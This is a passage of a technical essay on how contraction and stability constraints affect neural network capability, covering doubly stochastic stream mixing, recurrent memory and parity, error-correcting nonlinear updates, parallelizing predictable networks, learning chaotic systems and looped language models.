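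The constraint requires every mixing matrix to have nonnegative entries and rows and columns that each sum to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones. Such a matrix never increases a signal's norm, because its largest singular value is 1. The product of two such matrices has the same properties, so the limit holds at any depth, as *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) explains. The model produces such a matrix by exponentiating every entry of a learned matrix and then repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns until their sums are close to 1.

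For example, in a model with two streams, if each layer keeps all of each stream and adds 10% of the other, the part they share grows by 10% per layer and is about 300 times as large after 60 layers. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the shared part stays the same size, but the difference between the streams shrinks by 20% per layer. Almost none of that difference remains after 60 layers unless other parts of the model renew it.

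DeepSeek adopted the constraint in its V4 series of language models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives stability as the reason. A capable model can therefore work with a strict limit on amplification along its main signal path. This is only limited evidence against premise 4, because the constraint doesn't apply to the attention and fully connected layers, so it doesn't give the whole model a small Lipschitz bound. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that the constraint restricts what the mixing can express. That restriction may come from requiring weighted averages rather than from limiting amplification. Rotating the streams, for example, wouldn't amplify any signal either, but most rotation matrices have negative entries, which the constraint forbids.

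## What contraction costs and gains in recurrent networks

A feed-forward network reads its whole input at once, so a small Lipschitz bound doesn't make it forget anything. A recurrent network has to store what it needs from earlier inputs in its state, and a contracting one loses some of that information at every step. If premise 4 (that removing sensitivity removes capability) holds for any ability, it should hold for memory.

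### How fast a contracting network forgets

If a recurrent network contracts by a factor of 0.9 per step, a difference in its starting state shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size after 100 steps. The effect of early inputs fades in the same way, because they affect later steps only through the state.

Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, calculated how much of the past such a network can use. Suppose each step multiplies differences by at most λ, and no single input can move the state by more than B. Someone who starts the network from zero and feeds it only the most recent inputs gets within ε of its true state after

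log(B / ((1 − λ)ε)) / log(1/λ)

inputs. With B = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 66 inputs for λ = 0.9 and 917 for λ = 0.99. A feed-forward network that reads a window of this length can therefore replace the recurrent one. Miller and Hardt also proved that gradient descent, with a suitably shrinking step size, finds almost the same weights for both.

### Parity and the sign flip

For some tasks, no window of recent inputs is long enough. In the parity task, a network reads a row of zeros and ones and must report after each digit whether the number of ones so far is odd. If two rows differ only in their first digit, the correct answers for them are opposite after every digit, but a contracting network's states for the two rows get closer at each step.

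A linear rule with a single number h as its state can solve the task. It leaves h unchanged when it reads a 0 and applies

h → 1 − h

when it reads a 1. Starting from 0, the state alternates between 1 and 0. The multiplier is −1, so the rule flips differences without shrinking them. With a multiplier of −0.9, the gap between the odd and even states would almost vanish after 100 ones. With a positive multiplier below 1, the state would stop alternating and creep towards a limit. A multiplier of exactly 1 allows the network to count the ones, but the count needs more and more digits, and the readout still has to work out whether it is odd.

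Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved a general version of this for linear recurrent networks. These networks, which include the well-known Mamba and DeltaNet, are popular because they run quickly on parallel hardware. At each step, the network multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the input. A matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it scales vectors along the directions it doesn't turn. With finite precision, such a network can solve parity for inputs of every length only if at least one of its matrices has a negative or complex eigenvalue. Counting modulo 3 requires complex eigenvalues, which correspond to rotations.

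Standard versions of Mamba and DeltaNet keep all eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues extended the range to between −1 and 1, trained both versions on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols, and tested them on 40 to 256. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy:

| Network | Eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
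| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

These results are the best of three runs. The change did not harm the training of language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and they performed about as well as the originals on ordinary text. DeltaNet also became better at predicting code and mathematics.

Parity is thus a clear case where contraction removes a capability. But the matrices that solve it never amplify differences, so the task only requires a network to preserve them.

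Language models can also keep information outside a recurrent state, because attention can look back at the text. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, analysed a task that combines parity with looking up one digit in a row of digits. A hybrid of recurrent and attention layers, similar to the open model Qwen3-Next, can solve it without writing any intermediate steps. At fixed precision, a purely recurrent model needs a state that grows in proportion to the row's length, and a model with only attention needs to write out a number of steps that grows as a power of that length.

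### Storing a bit robustly makes it hard to learn

The sign flip preserves the stored bit, but it preserves errors too. A nonlinear rule can correct them. For example, the map

h → tanh(2h)

has two stable resting states, at about 0.96 and −0.96, and can store one bit by staying near one of them. The slope at both is about 0.17, so every step removes about five sixths of a small error.

The same slope makes the memory hard to learn, because it also multiplies the gradient at every step back in time. After ten steps near a resting state, the gradient is about 0.00000002 times its original size. In 1994, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi described the dilemma that a network's gradients vanish if it stores a bit robustly. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) generalizes this by proving that in any recurrent network that settles into a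 stable resting state or cycle, the influence of an early state on a late one shrinks exponentially.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a common compromise. It computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each stored value to keep. With a gate at 0.99, about 37% of the gradient through a stored value remains after 100 steps, but so does about 37% of any error in that value.

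The dilemma is about learning a memory from distant examples. It doesn't prevent a network from having one.

### Stable networks on text and music

Miller and Hardt tested how contraction affects performance on four tasks that were standard at the time. They trained ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs, then retrained the best of each while forcing it to contract for every possible input. For the ordinary networks, they kept every singular value of the recurrent weight matrix below 1 after each update. For the LSTMs, they imposed a condition that guarantees contraction but is stricter than necessary.

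| Task and measure | Ordinary network, free | Ordinary network, contracting | LSTM, free | LSTM, contracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales, loss | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling travel queries, F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words, perplexity | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters, bits each | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Contraction barely hurt the ordinary networks' performance. It made the LSTMs, the best language models in the comparison, clearly worse at language. Part of that loss may come from the strict contraction condition, or from keeping settings that Miller and Hardt had tuned for the unconstrained networks.

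Their measurements of the unconstrained LSTMs support this explanation. On real text, and for the worst-case states they could find, the character model contracted over blocks of about 80 steps and the word model over blocks of about 100. These LSTMs therefore also lost information about earlier inputs, but more slowly than the constrained ones. As Miller and Hardt note, when a contracting network matches an unconstrained one, either the task doesn't need long memory or the unconstrained network doesn't have it. The ties in the table are therefore little evidence about tasks that do need long memory, such as parity.

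Ruling out chaos is a weaker restriction than contraction. Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, designed a network in which each unit keeps a gated fraction of its own squashed state and adds a gated function of the input. They proved that the network is never chaotic and that its activity dies away without input. It predicted words about as well as an LSTM. Its gates depend on the other units' states, so the units can still affect one another. *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a variant whose gates do not depend on the state, which guarantees that the states of two copies given the same input converge.

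### Contraction towards each stored state

Many networks that can solve parity in theory fail on long sequences in practice. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, attribute this to the networks' inability to correct errors. The paper's first theorem is about affine updates, which multiply the state by a matrix and add a vector. The matrix and vector can depend on the input but not on the state, as in Mamba and DeltaNet.

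Take a sequence of inputs that returns every stored value to itself, such as two ones in the parity task. Its combined effect on the hidden state h is also affine, so it has the form Ah + b. Let c₁ and c₂ be the hidden states that represent two stored values. The sequence must return each of them to itself, so

A(c₁ − c₂) = (Ac₁ + b) − (Ac₂ + b) = c₁ − c₂

The matrix A therefore leaves the direction between the two states unchanged, and an error along that direction does not shrink from one return to the next. Under the rule h → 1 − h, for example, a state that should be 0 but is 0.1 goes to 0.9, back to 0.1, and so on forever. New errors add to old ones, so if the stored states are 1 apart and each return adds 0.001 in the same direction, the state is halfway to the wrong value after 500 returns.

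A nonlinear update can avoid this. Suppose a network applies tanh(2h) when it reads a 0 and tanh(−2h) when it reads a 1. It tracks parity by switching between states near 0.96 and −0.96, and it also corrects errors. If the state is 0.80 instead of 0.96, reading two zeros moves it to 0.92 and then 0.95.

Chung and colleagues call this conditional contraction, meaning that differences shrink around each stored state but the stored states stay apart. Global contraction would also pull the stored states together and erase the memory. Conditional contraction still requires some amplification. The map tanh(2h) sends each resting state to itself, so its average slope between them is 1. The slope is only 0.17 at either end, so it must exceed 1 somewhere in the middle, and at zero it is 2. The network is sensitive there for the same reason a classifier is sensitive at the border between two classes.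 But it spends almost all its time near the resting states, where its Lyapunov exponent is about −1.8, far from the edge of chaos.

To test the theory, Chung and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 60 symbols and measured the longest sequence, up to 1,000 symbols, on which they were still at least 90% accurate. The tasks were parity, adding numbers modulo 6, and keeping track of the order of three objects as they are rearranged. These are the better results of one-layer and two-layer versions:

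| Network | Update | Parity | Modulo 6 | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | affine | 60 | 60 | failed |
| Mamba with negative multipliers | affine | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | affine | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Recurrent network with input-only gates | affine | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| tanh recurrent network | state-dependent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recurrent network with state-dependent gates | state-dependent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

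Parity is the easiest of the three for affine networks because an error that only flips its sign is harmless as long as it is smaller than half the gap between the two stored states. Each result is the best from a large search over settings and random seeds, so the table shows what the networks can learn but not how reliably they learn it.

The researchers also added a small random change to the hidden state at step 20 of the three-objects task. Both state-dependent networks shrank it by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. The Mamba variants also shrank it, but only because they let everything in the state decay, including the differences between stored values. The network with input-only gates amplified it, yet its one-layer version stayed accurate for 500 symbols. Its stored states moved apart as the errors grew, so the errors rose only slowly relative to the gap between states.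 In affine networks, the time at which errors reached half the gap predicted failure well. It had a correlation of 0.87 with the longest sequence a network could handle, with both on a logarithmic scale.

The form of the nonlinearity mattered less. Replacing tanh with ReLU, a maximum or pairwise sorting also reached 1,000 symbols on the three-objects task, but rescaling the whole state to a standard length failed. Rescaling scales every direction by the same factor, so it can't selectively remove an error that points towards the wrong stored state.

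These experiments also show a way around the 1994 dilemma. Training began with sequences of two symbols and doubled the length each time a network succeeded. A network could learn the correct update on short sequences, where gradients had few steps in which to vanish, and then apply it to much longer ones.

### Predictable dynamics and parallel computation

Stability also has a practical benefit. Nonlinear recurrent networks are slow on parallel hardware because each state depends on the one before. One workaround is to guess the whole sequence of states, measure how far each state is from the value computed from the previous state, and correct them all together using a linear approximation. Parallel hardware can make each correction in time proportional to log T for a sequence of T steps, so the method is fast if it needs few corrections.

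Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025) proved in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* that the difficulty of parallelizing a model depends on its Lyapunov exponent. In a chaotic system, a guessed sequence can almost satisfy the update rule at every step and still be far from the true sequence, because a tiny early error grows. Ignoring short-term fluctuations, a guess with an error of size 1 can violate the rule by as little as 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ when the exponent is 0.1 and the sequence has 1,000 steps. When the exponent is −0.1, the violation is at least about 0.1 at any length, so the method can detect and remove the error. For sufficiently contracting systems, the total time grows only as (log T)², where T is the number of steps.

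In random recurrent networks, the number of corrections rose sharply as the exponent passed zero. The parallel method was about ten times faster than step-by-step computation for predictable networks and about ten times slower for chaotic ones. It also worked well for a system with two wells, which is stable inside each well and unstable between them, because the average exponent was slightly negative (−0.0145). Networks with conditional contraction should therefore benefit, as long as they spend little time between their stored states.

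This advantage matters for capability because it makes larger nonlinear networks practical to train. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a 7-billion-parameter recurrent language model by Danieli and colleagues that limits the norms of its weight matrices and performs strongly.

### Learning chaotic targets

A network that has to imitate a chaotic system, such as the weather, by running on its own must also be chaotic, so it cannot be contracting. For such tasks, premise 4 is true by definition.

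Mikhaeil and colleagues proved that training then runs into the opposite of the 1994 dilemma: the gradients explode, as they do in deep networks in the chaotic phase. No choice of architecture avoids this without also ruling out chaos. Their remedy is to reset the network's state to match the data at regular intervals during training, which stops the growth. They recommend an interval of

ln 2 / λ

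where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent of the data. This is the time in which a small error doubles.

The best reset intervals in their experiments agreed well with this formula, both for simulated systems and for temperature records from a weather station. An LSTM reproduced the shape of the Lorenz system's motion well when they reset it every 30 steps, but not every 5 or every 200. The network misses slower patterns if it is reset too often, and its gradients explode if it is reset too rarely. Limiting the size of the gradients, the usual remedy, worked much worse.

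A network that keeps receiving measurements of a chaotic system doesn't need to be chaotic itself. Gonzalez and colleagues studied observers, which are copies of a system that continually adjust towards measurements of the original. The Lorenz system has an exponent of about 1, but its observer's was −6.3. Over 30,000 steps, the parallel method needed 3 corrections for the observer and 30,000 for the system, which is no better than computing one step at a time. Reservoir computers that follow the Lorenz system from measurements rely on the same effect.

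### Looped language models

Looped language models apply recurrence to depth. They send a text's activations through the same block of layers several times before predicting the next token, which adds computation without adding parameters. Training them is often unstable. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trace much of the problem to one part of the update. Each pass has the form

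h → Ah + Be + R(h, e)

where h is the state, e is the encoded input, which the model adds again on every pass, and R stands for the nonlinear layers. In runs that failed, the largest eigenvalue of the learned matrix A reached 1 or more in size, while in successful runs it stayed below 1. Parcae makes A diagonal and keeps every entry between 0 and 1. It trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, while the unconstrained design succeeded only at the lowest.

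The constraint did not reduce capability. With 1.3 billion parameters and the same training data, Parcae had a perplexity of 11.4 and a benchmark score of 28.4, compared with 11.9 and 25.4 for an ordinary transformer. Parcae used more computation, however, because it ran the middle third of its layers eight times. When Prairie and colleagues compared looped and unlooped versions of Parcae with equal computation, looping raised benchmark scores at the largest compute budgets but not at the smallest. After training, running the layers more times than in training helped little.

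Forgetting is less of a problem in this design because the model receives the input text again on every pass, so even a fully contracting loop would settle into a state that depends on that text.

But Parcae's constraint applies only to A and doesn't make the whole loop contract. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, examined small models of a similar design, with A set to the same fraction for every unit. Near their resting states, small changes died out eventually but could grow during a single pass. The map

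(x, y) → (0.9x + 5y, 0.9y)

behaves in this way. A change of 1 in y grows about fivefold in the first step, although every change fades in the long run.

Buehlmaier also trained these models on a copying task that required passing information from one loop to the next. With a fixed number of passes, they learned it about as well with A set to zero as with a learned A, so the nonlinear layers could carry the memory by themselves. When the number of passes varied during training, models with A at 0.5 learned the task, but those with A at 0.02 or zero stayed at chance. One trained model gave the right answer only within a few passes of the number used in training and lost it as the loop settled. Its resting state was more stable than before training, but it did the useful computation before reaching that state.
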